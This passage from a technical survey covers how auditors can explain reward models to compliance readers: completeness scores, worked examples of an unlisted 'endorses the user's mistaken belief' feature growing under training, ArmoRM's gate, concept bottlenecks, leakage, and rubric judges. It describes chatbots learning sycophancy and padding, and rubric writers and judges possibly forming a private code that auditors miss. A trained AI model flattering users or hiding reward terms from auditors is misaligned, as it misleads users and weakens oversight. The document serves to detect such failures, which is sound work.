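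η = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance),

using the best g available. For a single yes/no concept and a yes/no prediction, a formula in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) reduces the accuracy term to guessing the more common prediction in each group.

Completeness can drop sharply when one concept is missing. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that answers yes when an odd number of independent coin-flip concepts are true. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can predict the answer only half the time, so a list of 19 out of 20 concepts has zero completeness. A weighted sum of all 20 concepts would also predict no better than chance.

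The small network g can also make a feature list seem more useful to a reader than it is. It can combine separate entries for "agrees with the user" and "the user is mistaken", but a compliance reader who adds up weighted features can't. An auditor can check for this by computing completeness twice, once with a flexible g and once with a plain weighted sum. If the gap is large, the report needs single features for such combinations.

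Yeh and colleagues warn that a set of concepts can have high completeness and still make no sense to people. The completeness score also rises if a feature's value carries information beyond what its name describes. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues call this fault leakage in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025).

All these measures depend on which responses the test pairs contain. Movva and colleagues call a preference measurable in a dataset only if the relevant feature varies between the two responses in a pair. If no pair contains one answer that endorses a false belief and another that corrects it, adding a feature for endorsing false beliefs won't improve any of the scores.

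They also compare the features only with the learned reward, which "overall merit" would match perfectly in the earlier example of the flattering error. So the auditor needs a second set of labels, in which the policy's owner chooses between responses according to the written policy. If no weighted sum of the features can reproduce those choices, the features can't express the intended reward, even if the residual is small.

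### A small omission under optimisation

The following calculation shows how much a good-looking description can leave out. Let the score be

r = √0.96 · z + 0.2 · u,

where z is the part that the report's features describe and u is a feature that nobody listed, such as how strongly the response endorses what the user already believes. Before training, z and u are independent across the chatbot's responses, and each follows a standard normal distribution. The variance of the score is 0.96 + 0.04 = 1, so the readable part explains 96% of it.

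Agreement is how often the readable part and the full score prefer the same response in a pair. Across pairs, the difference in the readable part and the difference in the full score have a correlation of ρ = √0.96 ≈ 0.98. If these differences are jointly normal with mean zero, they have the same sign with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, or about 93.6%. The table gives the other measures for the same description, with the reward model's own choices as labels.

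| Measure | Value before training | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 96% | Rare but large errors |
| Agreement on pairs | 93.6% | The size of the errors |
| Recovered signal (from AUC) | 97% | Features that don't vary within pairs |
| Concept completeness | 87% | Combinations the reader can't make |
| EPIC-style distance | 0.10 | Responses that are rare in the sample |

One omission gives anything from 87% to 97%, so a pass mark for one measure means nothing for another.

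Now the developer trains the chatbot with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.2. That corresponds to β = 5 in the formula π ∝ π₀ · exp(βr), because β there is one over the penalty coefficient. For u, training multiplies the standard normal curve by exp(5 × 0.2 × u) = exp(u). Completing the square gives

exp(−u²/2) · exp(u) = exp(−(u − 1)²/2) · √e,

which is a normal curve with mean 1 and the same spread as before. In general, the mean moves by the feature's weight divided by the penalty coefficient.

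Suppose a compliance officer would object to responses with u above 2. Their share of all responses rises from 2.3% before training to 15.9% afterwards. The average reward rises by 5 points, but u accounts for only 0.2 of them, so the developer would see nothing odd in the reward curve.

This optimisation is strong, moving the mean of z by 4.9 standard deviations. Returning the best of 16 samples would raise the share of objectionable responses to only about 5%.

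### Measuring the residual again after training

A high score on old data doesn't guarantee that a set of features is adequate, because training changes which responses the chatbot produces. Skalse and colleagues make the same criticism of judging a learned reward by its accuracy on a test set. They also cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that optimising a reward that omits some of the relevant features can, under certain assumptions, be arbitrarily bad. A harmful behaviour may also be too rare in the old data to affect the average much. If only 1% of pairs contain one response that endorses a false belief and one that doesn't, a description can get all of those pairs wrong and still agree with the reward model on 99% of pairs.

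So the auditor has to measure the residual again on responses from the trained chatbot. Recomputing the table isn't enough. In the example, z and u are still independent after training and their spreads don't change, so every number in the table stays the same for pairs of new responses. But the average residual rises from 0 to 0.2, which is one standard deviation of the residual.

To see this shift, the auditor must fit the description on responses from the original chatbot and then keep it fixed, including each prompt's average. Refitting it on the new responses, or subtracting their own averages, would hide the shift. With 20 responses from each chatbot, a shift of one standard deviation is about three times its standard error, so the check needs few responses. Smaller shifts need more. If the trained chatbot doesn't exist yet, the auditor can use best-of-N samples as a rough substitute.

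A rising residual means that training favours something the report leaves out, which could as easily be good grammar as flattery. The auditor can read the new responses with the largest residuals and look for what they have in common. The check could also run during training. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) suggests monitoring unstable features of a sparse autoencoder during policy optimisation to catch problems early, but leaves this to future work.

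### What the example assumes

The figures depend on exact optimisation, a score that stays linear far outside the original range of responses, and independent, normally distributed features. Real training will break all of these assumptions to some degree.

The omission matters more when u has heavier tails. Suppose u follows a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance as before, which produces extreme values more often. The readable part still explains 96% of the variance. But after the same training, the mean of u moves by 2 instead of 1, and the share of responses with u above 2 rises from 3% to 37%. If the KL penalty coefficient falls to about 0.14, the formula has no solution, because the tilted distribution has an infinite total. Real features have limits, so in practice training would push the chatbot towards the most extreme responses it can produce.

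Correlation between z and u can increase or reduce the shift in u. If the correlation is 0.3 and everything else stays the same, the mean of u moves by 2.5 and 68% of responses end up above 2. Yet the share of variance explained rises slightly, to 96.7%, because z now partly predicts u. If the correlation is −0.2, the push on z almost cancels the push on u, and the mean of u hardly moves.

A positive correlation can cause problems even when the description is complete. If u had a weight of zero and a correlation of 0.3 with z, training would still raise the share of responses with u above 2 from 2.3% to 30%. The residual would be zero before and after training, so the auditor would have to look for the behaviour directly in the new responses.

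## Features named in advance: attribute scores and concept bottlenecks

One way to get readable features is to name them before looking at the reward model. An auditor can take attributes such as "truthful" and "safe" from the written policy, have people or a language model rate responses on each, and fit a weighted sum of those ratings to an existing reward model's scores. A developer can also build a reward model that computes its score only from the named features.

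### Nineteen objectives and a gate

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, a reward model with objectives named in advance. They started from ratings, such as a 4 for honesty, because choices between two responses lose detail, giving a pair rated 1 and 5 the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. They took 19 rated objectives from eight public datasets and put them on a common scale from 0 to 1. Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity came from HelpSteer. Five more, including truthfulness and honesty, came from UltraFeedback. The rest included a yes/no label for safety and five objectives for code.

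Next, they froze an existing Bradley–Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and used its internal state φ(x, y) to predict the ratings. Each objective i has its own weights wᵢ, and its score is rᵢ = wᵢᵀφ(x, y). They fitted the weights by ordinary linear regression, skipping missing ratings because most responses are rated on only a few objectives.

Most of the scores turned out to be highly correlated with verbosity. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted some of the verbosity score from each:

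rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity,

choosing λᵢ so that rᵢ′ had no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback.

Finally, they trained a gate, a small network that takes the internal state for the prompt alone and outputs 19 weights gᵢ(x), none of them negative, which add up to 1. The reward is

R(x, y) = g₁(x) r₁′(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) r₁₉′(x, y).

The gate learned from ten datasets of human and machine preferences, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss and everything else frozen.

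On RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model must pick the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The Bradley–Terry model it was built on scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. So a reward model can use named features without losing accuracy. But RewardBench only measures how often a model picks the better response, so these results are not evidence that ArmoRM's honesty score tracks honesty.

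Some of the names are also unhelpful to a compliance reader. "Argilla-judge-lm" means nothing to her, and a large weight on "ultrafeedback-overall-score" would mean only that the response earned a high reward because it was good. Helpfulness appears twice because 200 American annotators rated it for HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated it for UltraFeedback under different instructions. Later designs can use fewer attributes. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, published on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, uses an ArmoRM-style gate over just five.

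### Why one table of weights misleads

Wang and colleagues added the gate because they considered fixed weights too rigid. Safety, for example, should count for a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer but for little when it asks for help with algebra. The drawback is that attributes such as truthfulness no longer have a single weight.

Suppose a reward model has two objectives, truthfulness and helpfulness. On ordinary prompts, the gate weights them 0.7 and 0.3. On the 5% of prompts where the user states a mistaken belief, it weights them 0.1 and 0.9. The average weights are 0.67 and 0.33, which look fine.

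| Answer to a mistaken user | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Score with average weights | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Endorsement | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.74 |

A compliance reader with the average weights would predict that the correction scores well above the endorsement, but the reward model prefers the endorsement. The rarer the problem prompts are, the less they affect the average weights.

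With a gate, features that depend only on the prompt, such as "the user is mistaken", no longer cancel out when two responses to the same prompt are compared, because they can change the weights on the other features. A gated reward model can therefore learn to favour responses that agree with mistaken users, even if it has no feature named for that behaviour.

An auditor of such a model should report the weights separately for groups of prompts taken from the policy, and show how much the weights vary within each group. Averaging them over all prompts, as Nadaf does for ArmoRM, is reasonable for studying the network's internals but unsuitable for a compliance report. ArmoRM's documentation page on Hugging Face, *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, includes code that lists the three largest coefficients for each prompt.

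That code uses the final coefficients, after the verbosity correction, and an auditor should too. Expanding the formula for R gives

R = g₁r₁ + … + g₁₉r₁₉ − (g₁λ₁ + … + g₁₉λ₁₉) · r_verbosity.

The net weight on verbosity varies with the prompt and can be negative, even though the gate never outputs a negative number. Someone who read only the gate's outputs would miss the penalty.

The numbers also need units, because reward models score on different scales. Nadaf found that the average gap between two responses' scores was 4 to 10 points in Skywork's reward model, depending on the kind of pair, and 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM. To train the gate, Wang and colleagues multiplied ArmoRM's scores by a learned factor that started at 100. At that starting value, a gap of 0.05 corresponds to a 99% probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

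A single table of weights is accurate if the developer replaces the gate with fixed weights. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) does something similar in its experiments, mixing selected objectives from ArmoRM's 19 first-stage scores in fixed proportions.

### A concept bottleneck for rewards

A concept bottleneck model must compute its output from predicted values of named concepts. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to rewards in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* and called the result CB-RM. They list problems with ArmoRM, including repeated concepts, labels spread unevenly across datasets, and no evaluation of the concepts.

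CB-RM's reward is w(x)ᵀc(x, y), where c is a list of concept values and w(x) is a list of weights computed from the prompt. Because the weights vary with the prompt, a single table of them is misleading here too. For each concept, the model predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The variance represents uncertainty about the concept's value, such as how coherent a response is. Laguna and colleagues train the concept values and the weights together. Half of the loss comes from predicting which response is preferred, and half from predicting which is better on each concept.

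They used UltraFeedback, which has 63,967 prompts with four responses each, and ten concepts:

- helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity
- instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability

Labelling every concept for just one pair per prompt would take about 640,000 labels. That is expensive if people supply them, so the training procedure buys labels in batches and picks the ones likely to teach the model most. The best rule they tried was expected information gain. For pair i and concept k, it is

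EIG(i, k) = H(E[p]) − E[H(p)],

where p is the probability that the first response is better on the concept, E averages over plausible versions of the model, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. (Laguna and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, since the result could then never be positive.)

If a pair is a toss-up, every plausible version of the model might give a probability of 50%. The average prediction and each version's prediction then have an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain from labeling the pair is 0. For a second pair, half of the versions give 95% and half give 5%. The average is again 50%, but each version's prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits. The second pair is worth labeling because its label will show which versions are wrong.

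In five repeated runs, this rule improved concept accuracy faster than collecting labels at random. Choosing the concepts with the highest predicted variance made no significant difference. Accuracy at predicting preferences was about the same under every rule, so a developer who monitors only preference accuracy won't notice if the concept values are poor.

The experiment is an easier test than it looks. A judge based on GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, so "concept accuracy" means agreement with that judge. Laguna and colleagues also generated the preference labels as a linear combination of the ten concepts. Nothing else could affect a preference, so the experiment can't show how CB-RM behaves when the concepts omit something important.

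### Checkable labels and missing names

Naming features first lets an auditor check them one at a time. For example, the auditor can give the policy's owner 200 pairs of responses, ask which response in each is more truthful, and compare the answers with the model's truthfulness scores. There is no equivalent check for an unnamed feature such as entry 2,317 of φ. But the LessWrong post *do reward models encode what their labels claim* tested ArmoRM's labelled scores and concluded that labels are "necessary but not sufficient" for auditing.

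Naming features in advance requires labelling, which has to be repeated whenever the policy changes. A more serious problem is that the list contains only what somebody thought of or, in ArmoRM's case, had already rated. Neither ArmoRM's 19 objectives nor CB-RM's ten include endorsing a user's mistaken belief. OpenAI's evaluations had the same gap before the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users.

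When an auditor fits named scores to an existing reward model, whatever the scores miss goes into the residual, where she can measure it. A reward model built around a concept bottleneck may have no residual, because its score is defined as a weighted sum of its concept values. But training still favours any information that helps predict the preferences, and information that no concept names can only affect the score by being encoded in the named values.

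### How a score carries more than its name

As an example of leakage, suppose a reward model gives each response a politeness score between 0 and 1 and counts any response above 0.5 as polite.

| | Corrects the user | Agrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Rude response | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Polite response | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Suppose a politeness score equals 0.1, plus 0.5 if the response is polite and 0.3 if it agrees with the user. Polite responses always score above 0.5 and impolite ones below it, so an auditor who checks the labels will find 100% accuracy. But if the reward model gives this score a weight of 10, it adds five points for politeness and three for agreement. The report lists only "politeness: +10", so a compliance reader would see no reason to object.

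Leakage can arise without anyone training for it. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, using points on a plane in four clusters. A concept separated the upper clusters from the lower ones, and each half contained one cluster of each answer, so knowing the concept didn't help predict the answer. With concept values rounded to 0 or 1, a classifier was right 49.5% of the time, about chance, as expected. With unrounded values it was right 85.6% of the time, because an unrounded value depends on how far a point lies from the dividing line, and the clusters lay at different distances.

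They also repeated an earlier experiment in which a model learns only the concepts "is a 3" and "is a 4", then has to classify other handwritten digits as odd or even. Accuracy was 50.5% with rounded concept values and 67.3% with unrounded ones.

Rounding stopped the leak in these examples, but it also discards real uncertainty about a concept. Lockhart and colleagues kept some of that uncertainty by making repeated predictions with random parts of the network switched off, rounding each prediction, and averaging the results. On a dataset where uncertainty about the concept was itself a clue to the answer, this method scored 95.2%, compared with 51.9% for plain rounding. On the four clusters it stayed at 49.7%. Rounding also suits reward models poorly because qualities such as truthfulness come in degrees, and a rounded score would treat a slightly misleading answer and a complete fabrication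 alike.

### Definitions and measurements

The 2025 definitions of leakage compare predicted concept values with true ones. They use mutual information, I(a; b), which is how many bits of uncertainty about b disappear once a is known. Parisini and colleagues define concepts-task leakage as the extra information that a predicted concept ĉᵢ carries about the answer y, compared with the true concept cᵢ:

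CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, take all the concepts at once and ask how much the predictions add for someone who already knows the true values:

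I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

In the politeness example, suppose the four kinds of response are equally common and annotators approve of a response exactly when it agrees with the user. Approval is then independent of true politeness but fully determined by the politeness score. CTL is 1, its maximum, and the measure used by Makonnen and colleagues is 1 bit. If the model also has a perfect yes/no concept for agreement, the ICL between the politeness and agreement concepts is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

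An auditor should check each concept's CTL separately, because one badly leaking concept out of ten raises the average by at most 0.1. CTL can also miss information that appears only when several concepts are combined. The joint measure can catch this information but is harder to estimate. To estimate it, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then compare their errors. On artificial data with known amounts of leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell with the true amount. A few were negative, although the real quantity cannot be, so a small estimate doesn't prove anything.

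Accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models to classify pictures of simple 3D shapes, and both were 100% accurate on the concepts and on the final answer. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should do no harm. One model stayed at 100%, but the other, trained with a tenth of the emphasis on learning the concepts, fell to about 33% because its final layer relied on information that the true concepts didn't contain. Across eight settings, CTL correlated with the damage done by this replacement, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84.

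They also looked for causes of leakage. Training with more emphasis on the concepts reduced leakage, though never to zero. Removing some of the concepts the task needed increased it in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they tried. Using a weighted sum as the final layer when the true answer was not a weighted sum of the concepts increased it in 7 of 9 kinds.

The last finding is a problem for audits because a weighted sum is the form a compliance reader can use. If the list has no single feature for agreeing with a mistaken user, training favors encoding that combination in another concept. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several final layers on the true concept labels before building anything. If even a flexible layer predicts the answer badly, the list is incomplete. If only the weighted sum does badly, the developer can add the missing combination as a named concept.

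All of these experiments used classifiers. For a reward model, y can be the preferred response in a pair, c the judgement of which response is better on each concept, and ĉ the difference between the two responses' predicted concept values. CB-RM seems more prone to leakage than ArmoRM, because its concept values are trained partly to predict preferences, whereas ArmoRM's are fitted only to ratings. ArmoRM could still leak, because its frozen network had already been trained on preferences and models that fit their concepts first can leak as well. The correlation with verbosity that Wang and colleagues found might be leakage, or the original raters might have liked long answers. An auditor could test for leakage by checking whether the predicted scores correlate with verbosity more strongly than the ratings do.

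### Side channels

Some designs let information go around the concepts openly. In the simplest case the reward becomes

r(x, y) = w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ + h(x, y),

where h is an unrestricted function of the prompt and response. Developers add such a side channel because a strict bottleneck with an incomplete list can be very inaccurate. Parisini and colleagues warn that the model may come to rely on the side channel so heavily that the concepts become decoration.

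Another design, the concept embedding model, represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number, which leaves plenty of room for other information. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment on identifying bird species in which researchers removed up to 90% of such a model's concepts and its accuracy stayed essentially the same.

A gate is a milder case. It receives the whole prompt, including features that no concept names, but if two responses have equal values on every concept, no choice of weights can make one score higher than the other.

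### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else will be inaccurate, and people won't use inaccurate models. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Write C for the true concepts, X for the input, Y for the answer, and split each concept's representation Ĉᵢ into a part C̄ᵢ that encodes the concept and a remainder Rᵢ. The first condition, sufficiency, is

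I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

which means that the remainders R together hold everything relevant that the named concepts lack. The second, localization, is

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ),

where the subscript −i means "all the other concepts". Roughly, the useful information about a concept sits in the part that a person would overwrite when correcting it.

To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss that penalises the model if its answer is still wrong after all the predicted concepts are replaced with their true values. In his main experiment, models had to identify 200 species of bird from photographs using only 22 of the 112 available attributes. A model with almost no leakage was right 47.6% of the time, while a model trained with the extra term, and with 500 unnamed values alongside the 22 attributes, was right 73.3% of the time. The second model recognised the attributes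 about as well as the first, and correcting its predicted attributes improved its answers.

It also used the attributes in much the same way. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the two models' five largest weights for each species and found that an average of 4.31 matched. Two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points matched on 4.45. Without the extra term, the leaky model matched on only 2.01.

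These results show that leakage doesn't always make a model's concepts useless. They also support the practical argument that a partial explanation of an accurate model is better than the same partial explanation of an inaccurate one.

This argument is weaker for audits. The extra 26 points help someone who wants to identify the right species of bird, but they show an auditor how much of the model's success depends on information the concepts don't name. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a user can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but replies that the same is true of a non-leaky model when its list of concepts is incomplete. That seems wrong for an audit, which is about the model's output. A non-leaky model can't account for the true species, but its output depends only on its concept values, so a reader who has those and a simple final layer can work it out. He also leaves aside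 the main worry for reward models, that leakage lets them exploit misleading shortcuts, which he considers legitimate but not specific to concept-based models.

Still, a strict bottleneck isn't always safer. If the list omits something the policy covers, a chatbot trained on the strict model's reward isn't rewarded for respecting it. A developer may reasonably prefer the more accurate reward model, provided the auditor can see how much of the score the named features don't account for.

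Correcting concepts won't reveal a reward term that lies outside them. Let r = 2 · truthful + polite + h, where h adds three points for agreeing with the user. An auditor who changes "truthful" from 0 to 1 will see the score rise by exactly two points, as predicted, and changing "polite" will also have its predicted effect. Yet a polite endorsement of a false belief scores 4, higher than the 3 for a polite correction.

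The localization condition is useful to an auditor here. If h has its own channel, she can switch it off, count the pairs in which the winner changes, and read those pairs. She couldn't do this if the three points were hidden inside the politeness score.

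## Features written as sentences: rubrics scored by a language model

A short name leaves a lot unsaid. "Politeness" doesn't tell a compliance reader whether a blunt correction counts as rude. Developers can instead write the feature as a sentence, such as "The response corrects the user's factual mistake", and have a language model check each response against it. Researchers call a list of such criteria a rubric and the model that applies it a judge. In the simplest version, the reward is again a weighted sum:

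r(x, y) = Σ wₖ sₖ(x, y), with sₖ(x, y) = J(cₖ, x, y).

Here cₖ is the text of a criterion and J is the judge, which takes the criterion, the prompt and the response and returns a mark, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The score is the weighted sum of these marks, which a compliance reader can calculate by hand. For example, if correcting mistakes has a weight of 3 and being respectful has a weight of 1, a rude correction scores 3 and a respectful response that endorses the mistake scores 1.

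The auditor can compare the criteria with the policy only if every prompt shares the same rubric. Many systems write a new rubric for each prompt, so the criterion cₖ becomes cₖ(x). A maths question might get "shows each step of the calculation" and a letter of condolence "mentions the person who died by name". Both criteria are readable, but the auditor has no stable list to check. She could collect the rubrics for several thousand prompts and count the topics. That would show her what the system tends to write, but it wouldn't give her features with weights.

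*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training one model to write a rubric from the prompt and training another to judge responses with it. The rubric writer earns a reward whenever the judge picks the response preferred in the data. This reward doesn't require the judge to interpret a criterion as a person would, so the two models could in principle develop a private code, which would be a form of leakage. The judge also earns a reward for addressing every criterion in its explanation, but it could still misread them.

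### Compressing 70 comparisons into one list

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Auto-Rubric, a method that produces a fixed rubric. In the first step, called local induction, a language model is given one pair of responses with a known preference and proposes criteria that would explain it. A judge then ranks the pair using those criteria. If the judge picks the wrong response, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times. On data labelled by people, the criteria led to the right choice for 86.1% of pairs early on and 95.8% by the end.

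Many of the resulting criteria overlap. To compress them, the method turns each sentence into a vector, so that similar sentences have similar vectors, and adds whichever criterion most increases the coding rate:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²m)).

The columns of E are the vectors of the m criteria chosen so far, and ε is 0.5. Suppose every vector has length 1. A single criterion gives C = ½ log 5, or about 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves C at 0.80, while adding a criterion with a perpendicular vector raises it to ½ log 9, or about 1.10. C therefore rises when a criterion adds a new meaning, but it doesn't measure how much the criterion affects preferences. Selecting criteria by C could drop a rare and serious criterion because its sentence resembles that of a common one.

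The procedure stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria. A language model then organised them into five broad dimensions, such as "Clarity & Structured Presentation", with four specific checks under each. The resulting list is short enough for a compliance reader, but it has no weights. The judge reads the whole list and returns a ranking. The closest substitute for a weight is the drop in accuracy when Xie and colleagues remove a dimension, which was 7.1 points for clarity and 4.4 for factual accuracy. Those drops are in accuracy at predicting the labels, but an auditor needs to know how much the judge's own choices change.

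Xie and colleagues also ran the method on a dataset labelled by GPT-4. The resulting list includes a check that begins "Do not accept false premises uncritically", which is close to what an auditor needs to detect flattery of mistaken users. The list from human labels has no such check. Yet with Qwen3-8B as the judge for both, the two lists averaged 84.4% and 84.6% accuracy across four benchmarks, so an auditor can't tell from accuracy whether a rubric covers what the policy covers.

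### Criteria from a single contrast

In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) write a rubric for each pair of responses instead of one for each prompt. A large model first assesses each response on the dimensions that seem relevant, and must quote the passages it relies on. It then writes a few rules that explain the difference between the two assessments. The researchers keep the rules only if a judge using them picks the labelled winner. Finally, they train a smaller model to write such rules and another to apply them, with 3,000 examples for each.

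In one example, a user asks for an executive summary of a company. One response is a complete paragraph, and the other is a long, formatted report that stops mid-sentence. The system writes two rules, one against stopping mid-sentence and one against unrequested headings, and picks the paragraph.

A compliance reader would find that explanation easy to follow. But the model was given both responses before it generated the rules, so the rules may include truncation only because one of the responses was truncated. With other responses to the same prompt, the rules could be different. The method also doesn't score a single response on its own, and it could inconsistently rank A above B, B above C and C above A. An auditor can use these rules to investigate individual decisions, but not as a feature basis.

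### Learning weights for a bank of criteria

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, keep a permanent bank of criteria and learn how much each one counts. For a pair of responses a and b, the system computes

F(x, a, b) = Σ αᵢ(x) wᵢ zᵢ(x, a, b)

and prefers a if F is positive. The judge decides whether each response passes criterion i and which response is better on it. A pass for a against a fail for b adds 1 to zᵢ, and being better adds 0.25. The weight wᵢ is the same for every prompt and never negative. A small network computes αᵢ(x) from the words of the prompt and sets it to zero for most criteria, much as ArmoRM's gate reweights its 19 objectives.

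Training on 36,591 preference pairs runs in three rounds. A language model proposes criteria that separate the preferred response from the other one, and the system fits α and w. It then finds the pairs it gets wrong or barely gets right. For these pairs, a language model writes new responses that look plausible but are worse than the preferred one, and the system uses the hard cases to find more criteria. Between rounds, the system removes criteria that are redundant or rarely matter.

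The final bank holds 1,024 criteria, of which 86 were active in the last round, and the system uses six for each prompt. When Sun and colleagues kept the selected criteria but replaced the learned weights with equal ones, accuracy on their main benchmark fell from 82.8% to 64.3%. A report that listed the criteria without their weights would therefore mislead readers.

The bank is stable, but a compliance reader can't check 1,024 sentences. As with ArmoRM, the auditor should report weights by group of prompts, here by listing the criteria with the largest average αᵢwᵢ in each group. She should also check whether they make sense there. Criteria about code account for 32 of the 45,693 selections that Sun and colleagues count on their main benchmark, and criteria about science and maths for two, although the system is right on more than 80% of the pairs in both areas. It is hard to see from these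 counts what decides those pairs. (The total is puzzling too, since six criteria for each of 1,147 pairs would make 6,882 selections.)

### Accuracy against an unrestricted reward model

The last column gives conventional reward models, which output a score without any rubric.

| Method | Criteria | Training data | Accuracy with rubric | Conventional reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 5 dimensions with 20 checks, fixed | 70 pairs | 80.9% on RewardBench 2 | 78.2% and 86.5% |
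| Liu and colleagues (8B version) | New for each pair | 3,000 examples for the writer and 3,000 for the judge | 87.0%, average of three benchmarks | 81.4% |
| Sun and colleagues | Bank of 1,024, six per prompt | 36,591 pairs | 82.8% on RubricBench; 87.2%, average on general benchmarks | 61.0%; 90.3% |

The rows can't be compared because the benchmarks differ. The 81.4% is also a weak baseline. The best conventional models still lead on general benchmarks. Xie and colleagues list a Skywork reward model at 97.8% on RewardBench and 96.0% on RM-Bench, while even the larger version of CDRRM scores 92.8% and 87.6%. Rubrics have a large advantage on RubricBench, whose designers chose pairs in which superficial qualities mislead judges.

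Most of the reward function is in the judge, which the auditor can't read. Qwen3-8B scores 74.4% on RewardBench 2 with no rubric and 80.9% with the rubric. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model of the same size, goes from 43.8% to 45.4% with the same rubric. The small training set therefore doesn't show that 70 comparisons contain everything people value.

### What the judge adds to the sentence

In another example from Liu and colleagues, a judge goes beyond its criteria. The user asks whether JavaScript is a front-end or back-end language, and the judge again compares a short, complete answer with a long one that stops mid-sentence. A rubric from a simpler method has three criteria, all about the facts, and both answers meet all three. The judge picks the long answer for its structure and more detailed examples, neither of which the rubric mentions.

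A judge's biases can also affect how it marks a criterion. Suppose the criterion "is respectful" has a weight of 2, and the judge's mark out of 10 equals the mark people would give plus one point for every 100 words.

| Answer to a mistaken user | Words | Respect, marked by people | Respect, marked by the judge | Reward from "is respectful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short correction | 50 | 7 | 7.5 | 15 |
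| Long endorsement | 350 | 6 | 9.5 | 19 |

People find the correction slightly more respectful, but the endorsement's reward is four points higher. The audit report lists "is respectful: +2" and has no entry for length, although the reward rises by two points for every 100 words. A chatbot trained on this reward would learn to pad its answers.

An ordinary check could miss the effect of length on the judge's marks. If the auditor tests the judge on pairs whose respect marks differ by at least four points and whose lengths differ by at most 300 words, the judge and the people will agree on every pair. She should also regress the judge's marks on the people's marks and the word count together. The coefficient on word count should be near zero, but here it would be 0.01 per word.

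Rubrics can reduce a preference for length as well as hide one. Xie and colleagues trained a chatbot on choices made with their rubric, which asks for concise wording. After a correction for style, its win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 54.2% to 57.0%, while the win rate of a chatbot trained with a Skywork reward model fell from 55.1% to 50.3%. This is decent evidence that the criteria influence the judge, but it doesn't establish that the judge interprets each criterion as a person would.

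### Agreement with people and between judges

Judges can apply human-written criteria fairly well. On RubricBench, Sun and colleagues found that the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the preference labels on 55.2% of pairs when it had no rubric, 59.0% when it wrote its own and 83.1% when it was given one written by people. However, these figures measure agreement on which response is better overall, and a judge can pick the same response as a person but score a single criterion, such as "is respectful", differently.

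Some of the remaining errors clearly come from the judge misapplying the rubric. Both the learned bank and the human rubrics failed on 42 pairs, and Sun and colleagues attribute 19 of these to criteria that the judge couldn't apply reliably, such as a requirement to start with a verb. In another case, two pieces of code tied on the first six human-written criteria and the seventh slightly favoured one, but the judge chose the other overall. Scoring each criterion separately and taking a weighted sum rules out this last kind of mistake.

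They also gave the bank to four other judges without retraining it. Accuracy stayed between 77.4% and 82.4%, and they conclude that the criteria are largely independent of the judge. This is encouraging for developers but weaker evidence for auditors, because two judges that are right on 82.8% and 82.4% of pairs could disagree on anywhere from 0.4% to 34.8% of them. The learned bank and the human rubrics disagree on 26.8% of pairs, even though their accuracy differs by only 0.3 points.

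### Misleading and redundant criteria

*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) compared the probability that a judge gave to the correct response with and without a rubric written by the judge's own base model. For most rubrics, the difference was close to zero. An auditor can run the same comparison. If removing the rubric barely changes the judge's choices, the judge may have been applying similar criteria anyway, or it may not be using the rubric. She can't yet treat the rubric's sentences as an explanation of its choices.

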